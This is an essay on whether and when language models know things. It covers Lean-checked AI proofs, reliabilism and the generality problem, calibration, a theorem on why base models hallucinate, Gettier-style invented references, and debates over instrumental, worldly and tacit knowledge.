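A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can verify each one mechanically. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* in effect describes the aim as removing expertise and persuasion from the process.

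On October 18, a mathematician who had checked the written proof and found it valid would have had excellent support for the conjecture. Anyone who couldn't follow the proof had little evidence beyond the record of the system that produced it. OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results on October 6. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired another 14, which left about 95% with no known fault. Someone who believed a new proof only because 95% of a similar group had no known fault would be relying on bare statistics.

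The Lean check tested this particular proof. It would have failed if the formal argument had contained an invalid step, whatever share of the model's other proofs were sound. People who couldn't judge the written argument for themselves had more support for believing the conjecture on the 19th than on the 18th, although its truth and the way the model had found the proof hadn't changed.

Lean checks only what is written in Lean, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. The written proof may also differ from the formal one. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper.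 Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case the check supports the theorem but not the paper's argument for it.

People can also have this support without understanding the proof. Five physicists examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another famous problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they confirmed that the Lean version matched the problem, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Their trust in Lean differs from trust in a lottery's odds because Lean could accept an invalid proof only if there were a fault in the software, the computer or the way someone had set up the check.

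A successful check doesn't show that the model was justified when it wrote the proof. That depends on whether the model believed the conjecture and based that belief on the steps of the argument. A model that can run Lean on its own work is in a better position, because it can keep or drop a conclusion depending on the result. Astrid Lindgren's birthplace can't be derived from axioms, so no such check exists for it. To support an answer, a model needs records that go back to her birth, whether it learned them in training or looks them up when asked.

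## How reliable must a model be, and when is its correct answer only luck?

Reliabilists count a belief as justified when the process behind it mostly produces true beliefs, but they haven't agreed on a figure for "mostly". Before anyone can argue about the threshold for a language model, they have to decide which of its answers to count, because its reliability depends on that choice.

### One answer, many processes

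Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. This answer belongs to many classes, and the model may have a different success rate in each. The percentages here are invented.

| Process | Share of answers that are true |
|---|---|
| This model's output | 80% |
| Its answers on geography | 92% |
| Its answers about countries whose largest city isn't the capital | 85% |
| Its high-confidence answers on often-mentioned capitals | 99.9% |
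| Its answer to this question, in this wording, on this occasion | 100% |

All five rows describe the same event. If justification required 95% reliability, the model's belief would be justified by the last two rows and unjustified by the first three. The last row can't be the right one, because any true belief is perfectly reliable when it is the only one in its class.

Philosophers call this the generality problem. Its classic statement, *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998), describes a woman who sees a maple tree through her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The particular sequence of events, from light reaching her eyes to her forming the belief, happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process, which can occur again, has one. Her case belongs to several types, including seeing something,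 identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid object, in this case the window. People are usually bad at identifying trees behind solid objects, but not when the object is made of glass.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution:

- It must be principled. Choosing whichever type gives the verdict one already wanted is like explaining that a horse won because it was "the suitable type" of horse.
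- It must give plausible verdicts, so that beliefs from more reliable types are generally better justified.
- It must remain a form of reliabilism. One could sort beliefs into those based on adequate evidence and those based on inadequate evidence, but then the evidence would be doing the work and reliability would add nothing.

They call the prospects of meeting all three "worse than bleak".

### How to choose a type

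Everyday categories such as "remembering" and "taking a quick look" are too broad. A quick look is enough to know that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. "Answers on geography" is also too broad, since it covers both the capital of Australia and the length of an obscure river.

The philosopher James Beebe proposed using statistics to narrow the class. A factor *F* is relevant if it changes the chance that a belief in the class is true:

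P(true | class and *F*) ≠ P(true | class)

Beebe's rule is to keep dividing the class until no relevant factor is left. For Canberra, one might divide first by subject, then by the model's confidence, then by how often its training text mentions the country. But the dividing may not stop until each class contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Jack Lyons imagines someone who tries to multiply numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer for 2 × 2. The rule would eventually put 2 × 2 in a class of its own, where adding is a perfectly reliable way to multiply.

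Lyons classifies beliefs by the steps that produce them, together with any settings that alter those steps. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, applies this method to people who believe whatever an AI system tells them. He concludes that the method puts all these beliefs in one broad class, partly because the system goes through the same steps for every input.

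A language model uses the same process for every answer if we describe the process as multiplications and additions, but it may use different processes at a higher level of description. Saynova and colleagues traced how models complete sentences about people and found that recalling a fact, relying on a shortcut and guessing involved different parts of the network. Recalling a stored fact about Australia and naming a country's best-known city could therefore be two processes, and only the first reliably leads to Canberra.

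This is the most promising reply for language models, because researchers can tell the processes apart without first checking which answers are true. But they must still choose a level of description. Conee and Feldman point out that one act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a visual process and perhaps a face-recognition process, all of which are legitimate scientific categories. Recall may also be more reliable for facts about Australia than for facts about Nauru, even if the mechanism is the same.

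Buijsman keeps the broad class but measures reliability only over the cases in it with similar inputs and similar conclusions. He gives the example of programs that classify faces by gender. One study found an accuracy of around 99% for white men but as low as 65.3% for another group. On his view, someone may be justified in believing such a program's output for one face but not for another. For Canberra, the relevant cases would include rewordings of the question, questions about similar countries, and any others where the model answers "Canberra" or should.

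He requires the range to be large enough to exclude tricks like adding 2 and 2, and the reliability within it to be no accident. But he leaves explaining "no accident" to future work, and he doesn't say exactly how similar the cases must be. According to PhilArchive's guide to the topic, it is still undecided whether any of the proposed solutions works. Some reliabilists answer that every plausible theory of justification has a version of this problem. If they're right, the problem counts less against reliabilism, but that doesn't help us decide whether the model's belief about Canberra is justified.

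### Does calibration pick out a type?

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and so on for other confidence levels. Calibration suggests another reply to the generality problem, which is to judge an answer by how often the model is right when it is equally confident.

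The proposal does well on two of Conee and Feldman's conditions. It applies one rule to every answer, and a model's confidence is a fact about the model that doesn't presuppose anything about good evidence. But it doesn't always give plausible verdicts. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, half about capitals and half about medical law, and gets 99% of the capitals and 81% of the law questions right. Overall, 900 of the answers are correct, so the model is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level, but 90% is too low for capitals and too high for medical law. One could assess the two subjects separately, but deciding which subjects to separate raises the generality problem again.

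Good calibration also doesn't require reliability. A model that was 30% confident in every answer and right 30% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody would say it knew the answers.

Post-training can also spoil calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers. Confidence may therefore indicate reliability best in base models, which, according to Hofweber and colleagues, have no beliefs to justify.

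Later models were still badly calibrated on very hard questions. Calibration error measures the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a wiki page about a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, lists results from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 45.9% correctly with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.4% correctly with an error of 46%. Mistakes in the benchmark's official answers may account for some of that error, since one investigation suggested that around 30% of those for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

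Calibration does give reliabilists a reason to separate confident answers from hesitant ones, but they still need another way to decide which questions belong together. *Beyond transparency* (2025) faces the same problem. It judges an algorithm by "reliability indicators" such as test results and established practice, which can show that the algorithm is reliable on a class of cases once someone has chosen the class.

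### Why a base model makes false statements

Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-trained base model would make false statements even if all the text it learned from were true. They reason that a model that assigns a probability to every statement can also be used to judge whether statements are true, by accepting those with high probability and rejecting the rest. If these judgments are often wrong, the model must also often generate false statements.

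Birthdays make this easier to follow. Ignoring leap years, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. Suppose half the statements in a test give someone's true birthday and half give a wrong date picked at random. The model accepts a date if it gives it a probability above 1/364, which is one divided by the number of wrong dates. If *m* is the share of statements that it misjudges, then

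share of false statements it writes ≥ 2*m* − (correct answers / wrong answers) − δ

Here "correct answers / wrong answers" is 1/364. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often they occur in its training text.

The model can misjudge a statement in two ways, and both lead it to write false statements. If it accepts a wrong date, it gives that date a probability above 1/364 and will sometimes write it. If it rejects the right date, it gives that date a probability of at most 1/364, and nearly all the probability the date should have had goes to other statements. These are wrong dates, unless they are statements the model accepts, which would make δ larger. The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

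Suppose the model has never read the birthday of anyone in the test and gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below 1/364, so it rejects every date. It misjudges all the true statements and none of the false ones, so *m* is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364 (about 99.7%) of the birthdays it writes will be wrong. The real figure is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

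Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model wrote the statements it accepts much more or less often than they occur in the training text, it could predict that text better by rescaling their probabilities, and training pushes it to do so. δ is a much weaker measure than ordinary calibration because it compares the model with its training text at only one level of probability.

### Facts that appear only once

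A real model's training text includes some people's birthdays and not others. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. If someone catches 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of similar questions will be about people whose birthday isn't in the text. A model that has to guess those birthdays will nearly always be wrong.

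Facts that a model has seen only once matter because their number indicates how many other facts the text has left out. This is true even if the model remembers every one of them perfectly.

Let *s* be the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, and *N* the total number of statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

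The second term is 2/364 because "I don't know" now also counts as a correct answer. The third allows for chance variation in which facts the text includes. If *s* is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is as follows.

| Birthday statements in training | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 15.3% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

With only 10,000 statements, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. In their summary, Kalai and colleagues say that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong in such a case, but this is an approximation for very large amounts of text.

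The result depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so that every possible answer is equally likely and knowing one doesn't help with another. This is nearly true of birthdays. It is less true of birthplaces, which a surname may suggest, or of capitals, which are often large cities.
- The questions are about the same people in the same proportions as the training text. Someone who asks only about obscure people will see more errors.
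- The training text contains no falsehoods, and there is only one way to state each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail.
- δ is small, as it should be after pretraining.

The argument doesn't depend on the model predicting one word at a time, and it doesn't cover every mistake. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The question contained the information needed, and the related model R1 answered correctly by spelling the word out.

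The theorem is compatible with a base model knowing a great deal. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and large models seldom get it wrong. But the same model can write an equally fluent sentence about someone whose birthday it has never read, so its overall success rate on birthdays is a poor measure of how reliable either answer is. A reliabilist therefore has good reason not to treat "stating a birthday" as one process.

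### When a model may decline to answer

Allowing a base model to write "I don't know" doesn't remove the errors, since the theorem already covers models that can give that answer. The model learns from its training text how often to write "I don't know". If people who write about birthdays nearly always give a date, the model will too.

The result changes if further training makes the model decline more often than the text does. Suppose the text always gives a date, but the model gives one only for the 80% of questions whose answers it has read, and declines the rest. It makes no errors, which the theorem allows because δ has risen to 20% and cancels out *s*. Such a model could be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, since it would be right whenever it was confident. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a table of stored answers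 and a calculator could avoid it by declining any question it couldn't answer with them.

They think assistants keep guessing because popular tests reward it. Nine of the ten tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so on those tests even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, so it should decline and score 0. At 95% it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

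Declining to answer can make the process behind a model's beliefs more reliable, even if the model learns no new facts. Most people know very few birthdays, but this doesn't cast doubt on the ones they do know, because they don't make up the rest.

### How reliable are current models?

A model's wording would help users judge its answers if it hedged when it was likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, do this. They asked 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing the crucial detail. For example, they asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and also just "Of which tribe was this chief?"

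The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. They got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to the complete questions. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The difference was too small to be much use for telling the two apart. If someone picked one wrong answer and one right answer at random and guessed that the more hedged one was wrong, tossing a coin for ties, they would be correct 56% of the time.

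The 75.3% figure probably overstates how confident the models sounded. Sadi and colleagues grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements rather than hedges, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words such as "definitely". They also told the models to be concise and turned any extended reasoning off or down to its lowest level, and some of the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, so the error rates are not a fair estimate of how often the best current assistants are wrong.

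*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%. Across the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once on a group and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

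Random errors alone can produce a fall of this kind. If a model has a 97% chance of success on each try, and its errors are scattered at random, it will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). But a model could also score 97% by always failing the same three questions in every hundred and always getting the rest right, and then requiring consistency would not lower its score. For knowledge, the second pattern is better, because the model is completely reliable on every question it gets right. A model with scattered errors could easily have been wrong on the questions it got right. The best five models succeeded at least once on every group, so many of their errors seem to be scattered.

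These results don't show how reliably the models recall facts. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. A random sample of easy questions would presumably give higher scores, so the choice of questions affects the measured reliability here too.

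### An invented reference that happens to exist

Cases like Gettier's are easy to construct for a language model. Suppose a user asks for research on sleep and memory in old age. The model has no particular paper to recall, so it combines two common surnames with a likely title and produces "Chen and Miller (2014), *Sleep and Memory in Older Adults*". By coincidence, two researchers with those names published a paper with that exact title that year.

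If the model believes that the paper exists, its belief is true, but hardly anyone would call it knowledge. Whether it is a Gettier case depends on whether the belief is justified, which raises the generality problem again. If the relevant process is giving references, and 95% of the model's references are real, a reliabilist has to say that the belief is justified, so this is a Gettier case. If the process is making up a reference when there is none to recall, it hardly ever succeeds, so the belief is unjustified and the model is in the same position as William with his coin. The second description seems better because it identifies what produced the answer.

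A proper Gettier case needs a good process that reaches the truth by luck. Suppose the training text included a library catalogue that was nearly always accurate, but a clerk had mixed up two entries and listed a paper by Chen and Miller that the library didn't have. The model recalls the entry correctly. By coincidence, Chen and Miller did publish a paper with that title in that year, in a journal the clerk had never heard of. The model's memory and its source are both reliable and the paper exists, but the catalogue entry had no connection to that paper.

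A similar case could arise over time. If a future decree moved the capital of Equatorial Guinea back to Malabo, a model trained in the summer of 2025 would be right about it again, but only by luck, like a stopped clock that happens to show the correct time.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that a common way of building AI agents systematically produces Gettier cases. The software usually records whatever an agent's tools return as observations, but some of these tools are themselves language models. An agent might use a "risk expert" tool to check whether a task is dangerous, receive another model's opinion, and treat it like an instrument reading. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering because a weakly supported claim seems to gain strong support just by passing through a tool.

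Romanchuk and Bondar are right that the label "tool result" adds no support. Suppose the agent checks whether the Chen and Miller paper exists by using a second model, which outputs "yes" because the reference looks plausible. Nothing connects its answer to the paper. A search of a good library catalogue is different because its result normally depends on whether the paper exists. Romanchuk and Bondar therefore want software to distinguish tools that only generate claims from those that observe the world or compute from observations.

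But most laundered claims would not be Gettier cases. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that a claim has support only if sound inferences link it to observations. A laundered claim lacks this link, so it is unjustified, even though the software treats it as justified. It may also be false, whereas the belief in a Gettier case is always true. A reliabilist would add that a second model can provide real support if it is usually right and doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Romanchuk and Bondar reject this because they think even an ideal language model produces claims and never observations. The same reasoning seems to rule out learning from a human expert, who also produces claims.

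### The right setting for the wrong reason

Chacón Sartori compares some of a model's real successes to Gettier cases. In the compiler experiments from March 2026, the model chose helpful settings in 72% of its attempts but gave correct explanations in only 41%, so at least 31% must have succeeded despite a wrong explanation. Chacón Sartori says the example in which the model predicted fewer accesses to slow memory was lucky in Duncan Pritchard's sense and wouldn't count as knowledge.

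Whether this is a Gettier case depends on which of two beliefs we consider. The model might have believed that the setting would speed up the program by reducing accesses to slow memory. That belief was false, so it can't be a Gettier case. The model might also have believed simply that the setting would speed up the program, which was true. If it inferred this from its false theory about memory, the case resembles Smith's inference from his false belief about who would get the job.

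A conclusion based on a false premise might still be knowledge. In an example by the philosopher Ted Warfield, a speaker counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has counted one person twice, so there are only 52, but he surely knows that he has enough handouts. His mistake doesn't matter because any similar count would have supported the same conclusion.

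The model may also have chosen the setting without relying on its theory. Chacón Sartori suggests that the model's choices succeed because its training text contains decades of sound rules of thumb about compilers. If the model picked the setting because such settings usually help, its success wasn't luck, even though it gave the wrong reason afterwards. This explanation weakens the comparison with Gettier.

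A success rate of 72% may also be too low to justify the belief that a setting will help, and a Gettier case requires a justified belief. The experiments counted an explanation as correct if the predicted measurement changed as expected, but a measurement can change by coincidence or fail to register a real effect. Chacón Sartori puts the resulting uncertainty at 10–15 percentage points. Some of the successes may be Gettier cases, but the study hasn't identified one.

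The failed remedies in the experiments on training neural networks aren't Gettier cases either, because a remedy that fails has not succeeded by luck.

### Safety or ability?

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Virtue epistemologists ask instead whether the believer reached the truth through an ability, such as good eyesight or careful reasoning. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. If one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back on target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's skill.

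The two approaches agree about some of the cases and disagree about others.

| Case | Is the belief safe? | Is it apt? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented reference happens to exist | No | No |
| The model recalls a catalogue error that happens to be true | No | No |
| Someone secretly publishes a paper to match every reference the model invents | Yes | No |
| The model recalls one real reference and invents four others | It depends on the method | Yes |
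| The model picks a helpful compiler setting but explains it wrongly | Probably not | Possibly |

The secret publisher is adapted from Pritchard's story about a man called Temp. Temp relies on a broken thermometer whose reading changes at random, but a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches it. Temp's beliefs are never wrong, yet he doesn't know the temperature. His beliefs couldn't easily have been false, so safety can't explain why he lacks knowledge, but virtue epistemology can, because he owes his success to the helper. Similarly, the model's references would all be real, but only because the publisher was making the world fit them.

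The list with one real reference resembles Henry's view of the one real barn. Sosa accepts that Henry has a basic kind of knowledge, because his eyesight worked properly and led him to the truth. He could say the same about the real reference if the model recalled it from training. A defender of safety has to decide whether the model's method was writing references, which could easily have produced a false one, or recalling a particular paper, which perhaps could not easily have done so.

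In the compiler case, the choice that succeeded was similar to others that failed, so the belief that it would help was probably not safe. But a basketball player who misses half her shots can still score through skill. Likewise, if training gave the model some ability to choose compiler settings, a successful choice may have come from that ability. Whether the belief is knowledge then depends on how reliable an ability has to be, and virtue epistemologists haven't agreed on a figure for this either.

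Pritchard requires both safety and ability for knowledge. His theory explains why the model lacks knowledge in the cases of the invented reference, the catalogue error and the secret publisher. It also implies that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, if his belief isn't safe.

It is less clear whether a language model can have the relevant abilities. Some virtue epistemologists mean character traits such as intellectual courage, which would be hard to attribute to a model. Sosa's basic kind of knowledge requires much less, and a stable disposition to recall capitals correctly might be enough. Chacón Sartori cites an argument by Ferrario and colleagues that accurate predictions don't make an AI system an authority, because real expertise also requires understanding. But even if expertise requires understanding, a child can know that Canberra is the capital of Australia without being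 an authority.

Another question is who deserves credit for a correct answer. In philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example, a man arrives in Chicago and asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. He gets correct directions and so knows where it is, but mostly thanks to the passer-by. Lackey concludes that knowledge needn't be to the knower's credit. A virtue epistemologist can reply that the man showed some ability, since he chose a sensible person to ask and wouldn't have believed just anything. When a model recalls where Astrid Lindgren was born, most of the credit belongs to her biographers. The same reply can be made for the model if it can tell good sources from bad ones to some extent. The reply fails if the model repeats whatever appears most often in its training text, even when that is correct.

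## Is the knower the model or the people who use it?

A guidebook can contain correct directions to the Sears Tower, but only its author and its readers know the way. A chatbot can give the same directions. Some philosophers think that the chatbot, like the guidebook, knows nothing, and that only the people who make and use it do. Others think the chatbot has knowledge of its own, though perhaps of an unfamiliar kind.

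### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with what they call instrumental knowledge, meaning knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. A model shows this knowledge by giving relevant and mostly true answers to a wide range of prompts. In the 2024 journal version, they describe instrumental knowledge as knowledge gained "by using next-word generation as an instrument".

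They contrast it with worldly knowledge, which depends on a world model, an internal representation whose structure matches that of things in the world and of the processes that affect them. For example, most people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. They can work this out from how objects move and respond to forces, without having read it anywhere.

GPT-4 gave the right answer about the ball and the box ten times out of ten. But when Yildirim and Paul asked about a sphere and a cube, it wrongly answered eight times out of ten that the cube on the sphere was easier. The change of words would hardly affect someone thinking about the objects. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 identified the task as comparing two phrases, then compared how plausible each was given the patterns in its training text. That method works well for common phrases but badly for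 rare ones.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but Kelly and colleagues found, using a test of easy questions, that newer models also have some trouble with variants of a question. Most of the errors involved pictures, so they aren't direct evidence about balls and boxes.

Yildirim and Paul think a model acquires instrumental knowledge because ordinary text contains many tasks. For instance, the words after "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) are usually a summary, so a model predicts them better if it infers that a summary is needed. They think translation may require hardly any worldly knowledge, since a system could match phrases in one language to phrases in another.

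Yildirim and Paul also give a reason why predicting text might produce a world model. The weights are too few to store all the training text, so training has to compress it. If the text contains thousands of reports of people stacking things, a few principles about objects' shape and weight would take up less room than the reports and would help to predict new ones. But most ways of compressing a text don't recover the facts behind it, and Yildirim and Paul admit that crediting models with world models takes "a leap of faith".

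Their best evidence is the model trained on Othello moves, which developed an internal record of the board. The researchers generated its training games by choosing legal moves at random. A follow-up study showed that a linear probe could read the state of the whole board from the model's activations. However, the training set contained more than a million examples of a very small world in which every square had its own token, and ordinary text doesn't divide the world up so neatly. Models trained on ordinary text gave much weaker results. One study compared how similar pairs of colours were in a model's internal numbers with how similar they look to people, and found a correlation of only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

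Yildirim and Paul concluded that in most realistic settings a model would have only partial worldly knowledge. A detailed world model takes a lot of computation, so they expected training to produce one only as detailed as common tasks required. A rough simulation can predict whether a spilt drink will run left or right, but not its exact path.

Later experiments support this expectation better than they support a flat denial that models have world models. Swapping Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that some of the model's internal structure matched the relation between cities, states and capitals, though the model also had a shortcut that bypassed the state. A model may represent American geography this way and still compare phrases when asked about balancing a cube.

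### The map and the abacus

Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied to Yildirim and Paul in 2024 with *LLMs don’t know anything*. They wrote that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. The knowledge needed to make and use these things belongs to the people who do so. The map isn't ignorant either, because it is a tool and isn't trying to get anywhere. Goddu and colleagues think a language model is the same sort of tool. It performs our tasks rather than its own, and its answers are true and relevant only by our standards. ChatGPT seems to write a first draft because people designed it to seem like a writer.

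Somebody has to read a map or move the beads of an abacus, whereas a language model produces the answer itself. This difference isn't enough to make the model a knower, because a pocket calculator also produces its own answers, and few people would say that it knows that 7 + 5 = 12.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that a tool can't be a knower. People breed and train guide dogs for their own purposes, and a guide dog at work performs its owner's task, but it still knows where the kerb is. Goddu and colleagues could answer that a dog is an organism with its own needs, and that it cares about some things regardless of who is using it. That may be the right distinction, but on that view models lack knowledge because they have no needs or goals, and calling them tools adds nothing to the argument.

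Calling the system a "model" doesn't settle the question either. A language model is a model of text in the sense that it assigns probabilities to words, and Goddu and colleagues are right that a model of something needn't turn into the thing it models. A computer model of a storm doesn't produce rain, but a model of a calculation usually does calculate. The two sides disagree about whether knowing is more like raining or more like calculating. Cappelen and Dever use the label "just an X" for sceptics who deny that a system has a mind by saying what else the system is, and the comparisons with a map and an abacus are open to that complaint.

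### Can prediction teach anything about causes?

Goddu and colleagues have another argument, which doesn't depend on calling the model a tool. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red, over and over, can soon predict the next colour. But they may have no idea that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or what would make them stop. Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction can give anyone the idea of making something happen, and that this idea is the basis of our knowledge of the world. They say that children get this idea from experience of their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

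They also object to the name "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists normally use for what an animal learns from the results of its own actions, as when a rat finds that pressing a lever brings food. A system that only guesses what comes next has not learned anything in this way.

A barometer shows the difference between predicting and understanding causes. When its needle falls, a storm is more likely. But pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Goddu and colleagues cite, uses "do" to mark an action, so the contrast is

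P(storm | needle is low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(needle is low)) = P(storm)

A learner that knew only how often low needles and storms went together couldn't work out the second line from the first.

But whether observations reveal causes depends on what the learner observes. Nothing interferes with the lights on the wall, so the sequence contains no clue about what would change it. In the Othello games, by contrast, the computer chose the moves at random, which made the games rather like a randomised experiment. A learner could find out what each move did to the board just by watching, and the model's record of the board suggests that it had learned this. Ordinary text is also full of reports of what happened when somebody did something, including the results of experiments, and most people who know that smoking causes cancer have only read or heard about the evidence.

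Goddu and colleagues could say that those people already understood what it is to cause something, because they had pushed and broken things as children. A reader without that background might learn which sentences about smoking to accept without grasping what "causes" means. This is a plausible account of how children come to understand causes, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to understand them.

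Their argument also applies less to models that act. In the compiler experiments, a model chose a setting, and the researchers measured its effect on the program. A model that gets such measurements back and uses them for its next choice has information about the effect of its own action. Goddu and colleagues would presumably say that speeding up a program is still our task and not the model's, which raises again the question of whether a knower needs goals of its own.

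Even if the argument is sound, it may not matter for simpler facts. Someone can know that Canberra is the capital of Australia with almost no idea why it is.

### A new kind of knowledge or a new use of the word?

Yildirim and Paul say that instrumental knowledge may be a new kind of knowledge. On their definition, it is hard to deny that language models have it, because the main evidence they ask for is a wide range of good answers, and models give those. The definition doesn't mention belief or justification. It excludes a thermostat, whose abilities cover only one task, but not a good search engine, which gives relevant and mostly true results for a huge range of questions. To exclude the search engine, they need their further claim that a language model works out the structure of the task. That claim is about what happens inside the model, and good answers alone don't establish it.

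They also say that instrumental knowledge must include some worldly content to count as knowledge in the ordinary sense. A system that translated well without representing anything beyond language would therefore have instrumental knowledge but not ordinary knowledge. So granting models instrumental knowledge uses the word "knowledge" in a new sense. Their more cautious claim, that models may also have some worldly knowledge, bears on whether models really know things.

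People already disagree about how to use the word "know". In a 2024 survey of 105 people by Fierro and colleagues, philosophers and computer scientists gave quite different answers about whether language models know things.

| | Models know | Models do not know | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 11% | 54% | 35% |
| Computer scientists | 34% | 31% | 35% |

About a third of the respondents were computer scientists, so 34% of them is only about a dozen people. Their answers date from 2024, when models could do much less. The two groups may also have disagreed about what knowledge is rather than about what models can do. Computer scientists in the same survey were more willing to accept that knowledge is simply true belief, and anyone who accepts that has less reason to deny that a model has knowledge.

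### Tacit knowledge

If good answers aren't enough, one might look for the right kind of structure behind them. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) does this with an idea that the philosopher Martin Davies developed in 1990. Davies wanted something between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if programmers have written the rule into a database that the program consults. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs happen to fit it.

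Conforming to a rule is weak evidence that a network uses it. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It conforms to the rule that animals with pointed ears are cats, but if all the cats in the pictures also have slit pupils, it conforms equally well to a rule about pupils. It may be using neither rule. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses very well because every picture of a horse in its data had a watermark.

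A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when nobody has written the rule into it, but something inside it does the rule's work and causes the behaviour that fits it. Davies set three constraints, which are roughly these:

- Semantic description: one can describe the system's inputs and outputs as meaning something.
- Syntactic structure: inputs that are alike in meaning share some feature that the mechanism responds to.
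- Causal systematicity: when many outputs fit one pattern, the same internal mechanism explains all of them.

A model with tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris should therefore use one mechanism when it names the city, suggests a nearby hotel and plans a walk to the tower. If it had learned each answer separately, its answers would conform to the rule, but it wouldn't have tacit knowledge of it. Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet his constraints. Budding argues that current language models are designed in a way that allows them to meet these constraints, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do.

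Her main example is Meng and colleagues' work on editing facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin said that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The single edit affected the model's answer about the route as well as its answer about the tower's location, as one would expect if the two answers had a common cause.

Later findings weaken the case. Edits of this kind often fail to change what should follow from the new fact. Hochman and colleagues found more than one route to most of the facts they studied. That needn't be a problem if the same routes serve every question about the tower, but it is if different questions use different routes. Calderon and colleagues found that the models they tested could sometimes recall a fact in one direction but not the other, so whatever helped with one question didn't always help with its reverse. A model may have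 tacit knowledge of some facts and a collection of separate habits for others. Researchers can test this fact by fact, which is the main advantage of Budding's proposal.

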